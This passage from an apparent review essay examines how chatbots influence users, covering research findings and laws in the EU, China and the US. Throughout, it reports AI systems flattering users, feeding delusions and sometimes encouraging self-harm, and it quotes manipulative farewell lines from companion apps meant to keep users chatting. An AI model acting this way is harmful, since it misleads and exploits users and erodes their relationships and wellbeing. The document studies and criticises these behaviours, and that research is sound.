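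The trial also bears on the disclosure test, because between 76% and 87% of people who had talked to a manipulative assistant called it helpful. In the shopping problems, signs of a hidden motive were mentioned by 13% of those who had the basic version and 29% of those whose assistant had the list of tactics. More might have mentioned them if asked directly. The trial comes closer than most to measuring whether people changed their minds for bad reasons, but only if one accepts the researchers' judgement of which options were bad. That judgement is easy to accept for a product that may not exist, but harder to accept for venting one's feelings in response to a quarrel, which the researchers classed as harmful.

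### Flattery and the wish to return

People often ask chatbots about problems that have no agreed answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on such advice with 1,604 people. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

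After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the responses 9% higher, and their likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions 13% higher.

The flattering version less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. Its users approved of advice that gave them less to think about, and the flattery may have helped produce that approval. Both points weaken the ratings as evidence a company could cite that its users endorse the advice.

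The size of the effect is hard to interpret because there was no neutral chatbot for comparison. The flattery may have made people more self-righteous, or the criticism may have made them less so. Some participants may also have been in the right in their conflicts. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the chat, so we do not know who later apologised.

### Whether wanting and liking came apart

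Two trials lasted long enough to show how people's attachment to a chatbot develops. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could come to want an AI companion more while liking it less, a pattern Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. The researchers asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and encouraged a relationship.

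To measure liking, the researchers asked how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt when conversations ended. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by about 3 points and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Sadness when conversations ended rose for every version, and somewhat faster for the warm ones. By the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were 5.8 points keener on having AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

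Wanting and liking diverged on average, but only modestly, and sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting. Participants had set sessions, so they could not show stronger wanting by using the chatbot more. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose access, and people may feel sad at the end of any pleasant routine. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall.

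Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence. But by their classification, 68% came to want it more and 41% came to like it less, so about 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. Wanting and liking therefore usually moved together. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence of dependence. About one more person showed this combination for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional topics.

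The trial is relevant to the endorsement test because it shows that one question about a companion can fail to reveal something that another would. Ruth might enjoy her evenings a little less each month and still find them harder to give up. If her provider asked only whether she would miss the companion, her answer would look more favourable every time.

The other long trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), bears more on the exit test because it measured emotional dependence and compulsive use. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On a five-point scale, people who used a voice ended up about 0.1 points less emotionally dependent than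 those who typed. That estimate compares people who spent equal time with the chatbot. Because the voices led people to spend longer, it does not show the full effect of giving someone a voice to talk to.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent by the end. But they chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one for a month makes people more or less lonely than not using one.

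The two trials seem to give conflicting results on personal conversations. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics. The different comparison groups may explain this, because people who can choose their topics may choose personal ones, perhaps when they most want support.

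### What could show that people moved for good reasons

Researchers could add several measures to trials like these to help judge whether the influence was legitimate, as well as how much people changed. Each measure can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | Where trials used it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI's claims | Both sets of trials by Hackenburg and colleagues; Costello and colleagues | An AI can select true claims that give a false impression |
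| Opinion after debriefing | Costello and colleagues | The debriefing may itself persuade people |
| Response to counter-evidence | Costello and colleagues, as part of the debriefing | People may agree with whoever spoke last |
| Persistence over months | Both sets of trials by Hackenburg and colleagues | People forget good reasons and cling to bad ones |
| Later regret | Not among the main results of any of these trials | People may be glad whichever way someone steered them |

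The easiest improvement would be to measure opinion again after debriefing. Cheng and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers all told participants what the chatbot had been doing, but only after the final questions. Asking the main question again would take a minute and would test directly whether the influence survived disclosure. It would also show whether the debriefing had undone any harm.

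A good test of how people respond to counter-evidence would include bad evidence too, like the horoscope in Nadia's interview. Suppose that, among people who have not talked to the chatbot, a strong argument against their view moves them 10 points and a weak one moves them 2. If both arguments move the chatbot's users only 2 points, the chatbot may have made them less open to strong arguments. If both move them 10, it may have made them less able to tell a strong argument from a weak one. Either result would be concerning, even if the chatbot had said nothing false.

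Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. About half hardly changed their opinion. The others typically changed theirs a lot early on, then partly returned to their original view. Researchers could use such a record to check whether opinions changed after a sound piece of evidence or after a compliment. However, being asked for an opinion after each message may make people think more carefully than they normally would.

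Regret is harder to apply as a criterion because, as Paul and Sunstein point out, people may be happy either way. A randomised trial partly solves this by providing two groups to compare. If people who used a warm companion regret the past year more often than people who used a cold one, the difference is evidence against the warm version. If neither group has regrets, we learn little, since Elsa might have none either.

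### A trial of Finley's feed

Checking accuracy is little help in judging a taste for jazz, but some of the other measures still apply. A company could randomly give new users either its usual video feed or one not designed to maximise viewing time. After two months, it could ask both groups what music they loved and how late they stayed up. It could then explain how each feed chose videos, turn the feeds off for two weeks, and ask again.

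If people still loved jazz after both the explanation and the break, that would support the view that the feed had introduced them to something they valued. If they slept better during the break and wanted a stricter limit afterwards, that would count against how the feed kept them watching. The company could ask users about regret a year later, when they had had time to find out whether the concerts were worth the money.

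Even a well-run trial could not show whether the usual feed caused Finley's love of jazz. Suppose 30% of people with the usual feed came to love jazz, compared with 10% of those with the other feed. If the usual feed put nobody off jazz, about two in three jazz lovers in the first group would love it because of the feed, but the trial could not identify which ones.

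## Evidence from chatbots in everyday use

Even a company that has never run a trial has records of what its users said and did. These records cover people who used a chatbot for their own reasons, some of whom were in serious trouble. But nobody assigned them to the chatbot at random, so it is harder to tell how it affected them than it would be in a trial.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

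Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

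A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. They compared this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor never misuses it. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient for a scale with only four levels, since a rating of "mild" would pass even if the human chose "none" or "moderate".

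Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What may be distorted | What counts as severe | Most common way it happens | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | It agrees with what the user already thinks | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | It passes judgement on someone's character | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
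| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | It writes complete messages for the user to send | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of conversations about software. Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

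The definition is mostly an endorsement test. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences, which is close to Watson's view. The requirement of accurate beliefs goes beyond endorsement and resembles Kanwal and Tran's condition on factual errors. The definition is not a reasons test, because a person can count as disempowered while keeping the full capacity to judge for themselves.

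Like other endorsement tests, this one requires a settled set of values to compare a judgement with. In one of the paper's examples, a person who sees the ecological importance of a forest talks to an AI and, under pressure they don't notice, adopts the view that economic needs should come first. The new view is a distortion when judged by their earlier values. If they still hold it ten years later, it may have become one of their values, and the only remaining objection would be to how they came to hold it.

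The ratings, by contrast, measure how much of the judging the chatbot does. Suppose a woman asks Claude forty times whether she is being unfair to her sister, and every answer is the one she would have reached alone. The conversation would probably get a high rating, although her judgement still reflects her own values. A single remark that changed what she cares about might not affect the rating.

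### Approval and regret

The researchers also looked for signs that users had been affected, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

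Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These remarks resemble the alienation in Christman's later account of autonomy. But the messages often led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and a user who got a warm reply might have felt that the same words expressed exactly what they meant. To separate inauthenticity from disappointment, researchers would have to ask users about the message before they knew how the recipient had reacted.

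In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign that this had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Like Bob after he becomes a conspiracy theorist, they may have been judging the conversation by an outlook it had helped to produce.

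Anthropic stresses that these users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and scripts and usually accept them. This matters for the history test because the users invited the influence. But someone who asks "am I wrong?" presumably wants an honest opinion, and has not agreed to flattery.

Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot tell whether this happened because the chatbot changed, its users changed, or different kinds of users left ratings.

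### When users say goodbye

Claude's users mostly asked for the influence they received, but companion apps sometimes put unrequested pressure on users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular apps, using the AI model GPT-4o to play the user. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 replies to this goodbye from each app and judged which were emotionally manipulative.

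Across the five commercial apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The researchers found no manipulative replies from Flourish, a wellbeing app that operates as a public benefit corporation.

They then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and sent a farewell when told to. The companion answered with either an ordinary goodbye or a manipulative reply, chosen at random. The person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

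| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds |
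| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 seconds |
| Restraining the user in words | The companion describes grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the farewell | The companion carries on as before | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Ordinary goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic.

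All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The paper describes an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half on average. Enjoyment did not explain these effects. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, with some reassuring the chatbot. A platform would therefore be wrong to count these extra messages as a sign of satisfaction.

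These tactics interfere with leaving even though the exit button works. The experiment can't show how strongly they would affect someone like Ruth, because its participants had not chosen to leave and had known the companion for only 15 minutes. After eight months, Ruth might miss choir because the companion says "I exist solely for you," or she might no longer notice the line.

Most users never see such a reply, because they close the app without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye 11.5% to 23.2% of the time. If the same held for the five commercial apps, roughly 4–9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. But people said goodbye more often in longer conversations, so the most involved users would see these replies most often.

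The audit does not show where the tactics came from. A company might have written them into its chatbot's instructions, or the model might have learned them from romantic fiction or from training that rewarded longer chats. Flourish's results suggest that a company can avoid them either way.

Users may react against some of this behaviour. In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A hint of something left unsaid is less likely to provoke this reaction. It kept people longest, and in the conversations the researchers read, only 4% of those who replied to it responded negatively.

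### Conversations that fed delusions

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied much more serious cases, using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many from a support group, who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. Some believed they had made discoveries such as faster-than-light travel, and others believed they had awakened a conscious AI. One of the 19 died by suicide.

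An AI model labelled the messages using 28 codes that the researchers developed by reading the logs. In a sample of 560 messages, its labels agreed with the majority of human readers 78% of the time.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some sign of sycophancy, but this count includes summarising what the user had said, which a good listener also does, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

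After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next few messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already inclined to talk for longer may have been more likely to become romantic.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. After 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. Users also sent 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, with a third of cases in two places and 17% in another.

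Delusions matter for the reasons test because psychiatrists define them as fixed beliefs that do not change in response to conflicting evidence. A deluded person is therefore no longer receptive to reasons on at least that subject. The chatbots sometimes made this worse by explaining the evidence away. Disclosure did not always help. One participant concluded that the chatbot was just an AI and might have lied, but stayed loyal because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

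The researchers had no comparison group, and they left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. We therefore cannot tell whether chatbots claim to be conscious more often with these users than with people who come to no harm. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots parts of the conversations of 18 users who reported such spirals, and the chatbots still produced the same kinds of behaviour. This shows how they respond to someone already in difficulty, but not whether they would have led the person there.

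### Is "AI addiction" a sound category?

Some users say they are addicted to chatbots, and researchers have written questionnaires to measure chatbot addiction, though it is not an official diagnosis. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction alone, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. They warn against treating heavy or habitual use as an addiction without convincing evidence of harm and impaired control.

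*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) asked people whether they open chatbots without having intended to, put off necessary tasks because of them, and lose sleep through excessive use. Someone in the middle of a good novel might agree with all three statements if they were about reading, so a scale built from such items can make almost any absorbing activity look like an addiction. The original scale had two other items, on anxiety when people cannot get access and on failed attempts to cut down, but the researchers dropped them because they overlapped with a separate measure of AI dependence in the same survey. These two items come closest to describing Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and the overlap suggests that "problematic use" and "dependence" partly refer to the same thing.

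*Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) also criticises most existing scales for assuming that using generative AI leads to addiction. Its own scale draws on interviews with users but still takes some items from the criteria for gaming disorder and from earlier AI scales. Interviews are a better starting point because they can reveal problems that nobody would look for in a gambler or a drinker, such as grief when an update changes an AI companion's personality.

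Reviews of the research are mostly cautious. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 22 empirical studies and judged the evidence moderate in six and weaker in the other 16. Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, call the field fragmented and ask for more experiments and studies that follow people over time.

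The best evidence that some people use chatbots compulsively comes from those who have tried to stop. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of Reddit posts in which people could not stop thinking about a chatbot, became anxious or upset when they tried to quit, and saw their work or relationships suffer. One reported chest pain when not chatting. Yamashita (2026), in *ITmedia NEWS*, describes another study of Reddit posts, in which teenagers said they wanted to stop using companion chatbots but could not, with use reaching 89 hours a week. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern without relying on people who had gone online to discuss addiction. Some of the most dependent Claude users kept coming back after saying they would act independently, and worried about reaching their message limits.

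Another kind of evidence resembles Hart's experiments with cocaine and money. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study in which young adults in Bogotá, under some conditions, found using AI tools more rewarding than money. But a student might give up a small payment because the tool will finish an essay due tomorrow, which is an ordinary reason to value it.

Compulsive use of chatbots probably exists, but the evidence does not yet support classifying it as a separate disorder, and nobody has a good estimate of how many people it affects. High scores on the current scales are weak evidence that a person has lost control of their use. Researchers could learn more by asking people to set a limit and recording whether they keep it, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media. They could also check whether people who say they want to quit are still using the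 chatbot a month later.

### Users who never complain

Records of everyday use are least reliable as evidence of cause. A man at the start of a manic episode may talk to a chatbot until dawn because everyone he knows is asleep. His chat log could look much the same whether the chatbot set off the episode, made it worse, or merely kept him company. Surveys that link chatbot use to loneliness have the same problem.

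Records also contain little evidence of what users would otherwise have wanted. Ruth's log begins with her first message, so it contains nothing about how she had hoped to spend her evenings. A provider could learn some of this by asking new users how much time they want to spend with a companion and showing them their answers six months later.

Influence is hardest to judge when users are content with it. Most of these studies leave such users out, because they have no reason to join a support group or post on a forum about quitting. Sharma and colleagues do include users who gave a thumbs-up to conversations the researchers considered risky. Some of them may have been flattered into approval, while others may have been right to be pleased, for example because they needed help with a difficult letter and got it. Treating all their approval as a symptom would mean assuming that the influence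 was illegitimate before examining it.

The trials found mostly modest average effects, while the records describe rare but severe harm. Both can be accurate, because serious harm to one user in a thousand would hardly change a trial's average.

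## Laws and developers' rules on influence

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules about influence before researchers could tell them how often it does harm, or to whom. Any such rule relies on some test of legitimacy, stated or not. The European Union has tried to define which kinds of influence are forbidden, while China has targeted emotional dependence more directly. American states have focused on children and people at risk of suicide.

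### What the EU prohibits

The first two AI practices banned by Article 5 of the EU's AI Act concern influence. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, they rolled back nothing already in force.

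The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, break each ban into conditions. A practice is illegal only if it meets all the conditions of one ban.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Disclosure, for (a) only |
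| Impaired decision | The technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision | Not required | Reasons |
| Distorted behaviour | The person decides something they would not otherwise have decided | The person's behaviour is materially distorted | None; this is a baseline |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same | None |

The Commission explains that Article 5(1)(b) does not require an impaired decision because children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make informed decisions. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this ban, since anyone can be lonely, but a company that exploits it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

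The first ban is broader than the view that manipulation must be hidden, because it also covers people who know that a system is trying to influence them but cannot control or resist the effect. It applies even if no one intended the manipulation, since a system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' 2023 analysis on this point. If the manipulative behaviour is incidental, the provider does not violate the ban as long as it took suitable precautions against significant harm.

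Authorities normally judge the effect on an average member of the group the system affects. This test could miss a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which misled only the most susceptible 2% of users. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

The harm condition excludes the most cases from the ban. It covers physical, psychological and financial harm, and authorities should consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban does not apply because any discomfort is temporary and the users' health benefits. The smokers are in much the same position as the woman whose husband put medicine in her tea.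 Article 5 thus covers only the worst cases, and an influence can be illegitimate without breaking it.

The Commission's two examples of companion apps also differ mainly in harm. One, which may be illegal, uses emotional cues to make its users dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicide. The other, which is not illegal, uses a humanlike design to be more appealing and keeps users more engaged, but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Most real companion apps probably fall between the two.

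### Manipulation and lawful persuasion

The Commission uses several signs to distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A persuader is open about the system's aims and how it works, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to evaluate it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation usually works covertly, often by exploiting a bias or psychological weakness.

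This is mostly the disclosure test, with some of the reasons test added. Consent can also make an unusual technique acceptable. For example, a language-learning program may use subliminal cues if its users know about them and freely choose the program. That seems right, since these users resemble Mele's smoker who hires a hypnotist.

Another sign is who benefits. In the Commission's example, a company persuades customers if it openly analyses their emotions to give them better support, but manipulates them if it secretly analyses their emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The two cases differ in openness as well as purpose, so they don't show how much each matters. Who benefits is also an imperfect sign, because an honest salesman may want only to earn money, and Irving may manipulate Tonya entirely for her own good.

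The last sign is compliance with other laws, such as data protection and consumer law. Companies can check this, but it is little help in judging influence that no other law covers. The guidelines are also non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could set a different limit.

### Distorted behaviour and distorted preferences

Article 5 of the EU AI Act protects people's behaviour and decisions but does not mention their preferences. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised this gap in a draft of the law. They argued that preferences and behaviour shape each other. When a recommender system learns what someone likes, it changes what it shows them, which changes what they do and then what they like. An influence could also distort a preference but lead to harmful behaviour only much later, when nobody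 connects the two. They proposed banning systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences.

Legislators kept the word "behaviour" in the final text. The Commission's guidelines have since narrowed the gap a little. They mention effects on how people form values, opinions and beliefs, and they allow for harm that appears slowly, as in addiction-like behaviour. But a change in values must still lead to a distorted decision and significant harm before the ban applies. If a feed made Finley care less about friendship, and Finley calmly spent the next ten years alone, an authority would struggle to identify a decision the feed had distorted.

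Adding preferences to the law would be harder than Franklin and colleagues suggest. They define a preference as any mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking. This definition covers every taste a person has, but it could miss a drug user who wants a drug more and more without liking it any better. They also do not give a way to tell a distorted preference from one that has merely changed. A court can ask whether someone would otherwise have bought a product, but to decide whether a new love of jazz is distorted, it would need one of the tests that philosophers still dispute.

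Their account of an informed decision has a similar difficulty. A decision is informed only if the person understands the relevant information, that information is accurate, the person knows how the AI is influencing them, and nobody is manipulating them. If manipulation is partly defined by the lack of an informed decision, as in Article 5(1)(a), the last requirement makes the account circular.

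### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's rules for humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, study tools and work assistants. The full text is available in Japanese in the law firm City-Yuwa's translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

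In China, providers must not aim for their service to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce addiction. Article 8 also forbids catering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It separately forbids psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Unlike the EU, China does not require significant harm.

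In City-Yuwa's translation, China's rule on catering to users applies only when there is both dependence and damage to relationships. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* treats either one as enough. Under City-Yuwa's translation, the rule would not cover a man who depended heavily on an AI companion but still saw his friends every week.

The measures do not define dependence or addiction, but a provider that notices signs of either must prominently remind the user that a machine is producing the replies. Providers must also give a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this second reminder as a response to signs of dependence, but the full text of the measures requires it for all users. The two-hour threshold is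 crude, but a regulator can check compliance without deciding who is addicted.

Article 19 sets the clearest test in these rules of whether users can leave a service. Providers must offer an easy way to leave, stop the service promptly when a user asks, and not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. An inspector could use transcripts to enforce this. The safety assessments that providers must file are less helpful because they cover how long people use a service but, as Just Security points out, do not score dependence as a separate category.

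China's fines are small, at up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations and 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health suffers. The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 5. But Chinese authorities can also order a service to stop, and the largest companies acted without waiting for an order. In early July, Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, announced that they would shut down user-created personas. Some users had about ten days to part from a companion they regarded as a lover, or from one modelled on a dead relative. Others, including parents of heavy users, were relieved. The first large effect of a rule meant to protect people from harmful attachments was to end many attachments without checking which were harmful.

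Chinese scholars disagree about how well the approach works. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of the measures with laws in New York and California. In her view, the American laws leave the relationship to the user's rational choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China starts from the user's vulnerability. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final measures for unclear definitions and for identifying vulnerable groups too simply. They want regulators to consider a user's mental condition as well. Mental condition would fit the evidence on delusions better than age does, but to assess it, providers would have to collect or infer very sensitive information.

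### California, TikTok and a Los Angeles jury

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. They must also suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors. An early draft would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can strengthen "wanting", but legislators removed that restriction, so the law does not need a definition of addiction. Oregon and Washington go further from January 2027 by restricting reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, but according to Just Security, these limits protect only minors.

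The EU has approached addictive design mainly through the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their designs create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It also accused the company of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok rejected the findings. The alleged offence was failing to deal properly with a risk, so the Commission did not have to prove that any particular user was addicted.

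American courts have to consider particular people. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood, and awarded her $6 million in total. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had testified that "problematic use" was different from clinical addiction. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and they could do so without settling whether Mosseri was right.

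This standard is less demanding than it may sound, since civil juries only need to find something more likely than not. Given the two-in-three chance from the imagined experiment on Finley's feed, a jury might reasonably conclude that the feed caused Finley's love of jazz. Jurors would also hear about Finley's own history, which the experiment averages with other people's. But a lawsuit needs a plaintiff who has suffered harm and objects to it, so lawsuits are poorly suited to examining influence that leaves people content.

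### What developers ask of their own models

Companies can set stricter standards than the law does and apply them to individual replies. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. Most such efforts are still voluntary.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to explain how its model Claude should behave, comes closest to the philosophical tests. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution also rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency.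 It treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

The rule on reliance is an endorsement test, and the rule on disclosure is a version of the disclosure test. Both leave a good deal to Claude's judgement. Claude has to guess what a person would endorse from what they type, often in the middle of the activity in question. And being comfortable disclosing an influence is not the same as the influence surviving disclosure. A father who openly makes his child feel guilty may be comfortable doing so. A model's comfort presumably also depends on its training, so a badly trained model could pass its own test.

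OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by selective emphasis. Selective emphasis matters because, as Costello and colleagues found, a chatbot can mislead people using only accurate claims. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which says the assistant should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself, even if a user sees it as a companion. This section resembles the Chinese rule more than Anthropic's, since it depends less on whether the user would approve of the influence and more on how it affects the rest of the user's life.

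The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Reaching the threshold is a reason for stronger safeguards. Because the threshold concerns what a model can do across a population, a model well below it could still manipulate one person repeatedly.

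Little has been published on whether models follow these rules. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. It also tested replies in deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance. Its automated grader judged 97% of an updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version. However, OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and has since replaced the model. The test also did not measure effects on users, such as whether they saw more of their friends.

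Anthropic's closest equivalent is a study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, who did not ask users whether they endorsed their reliance. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, the model in DeepMind's trials, had not reached the manipulation threshold. That threshold is for severe harm, so the result is compatible with the manipulative tactics that the researchers found in some of the model's replies.

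### Ruth says goodnight

Suppose that whenever Ruth says goodnight, her companion answers "I exist solely for you, remember?", one of the lines from De Freitas and colleagues' audit. She usually stays another twenty minutes. She is glad to have the companion, knows it is a machine, and is in good health, though she has stopped going to choir. To compare the rules, suppose also that each applied to her app.

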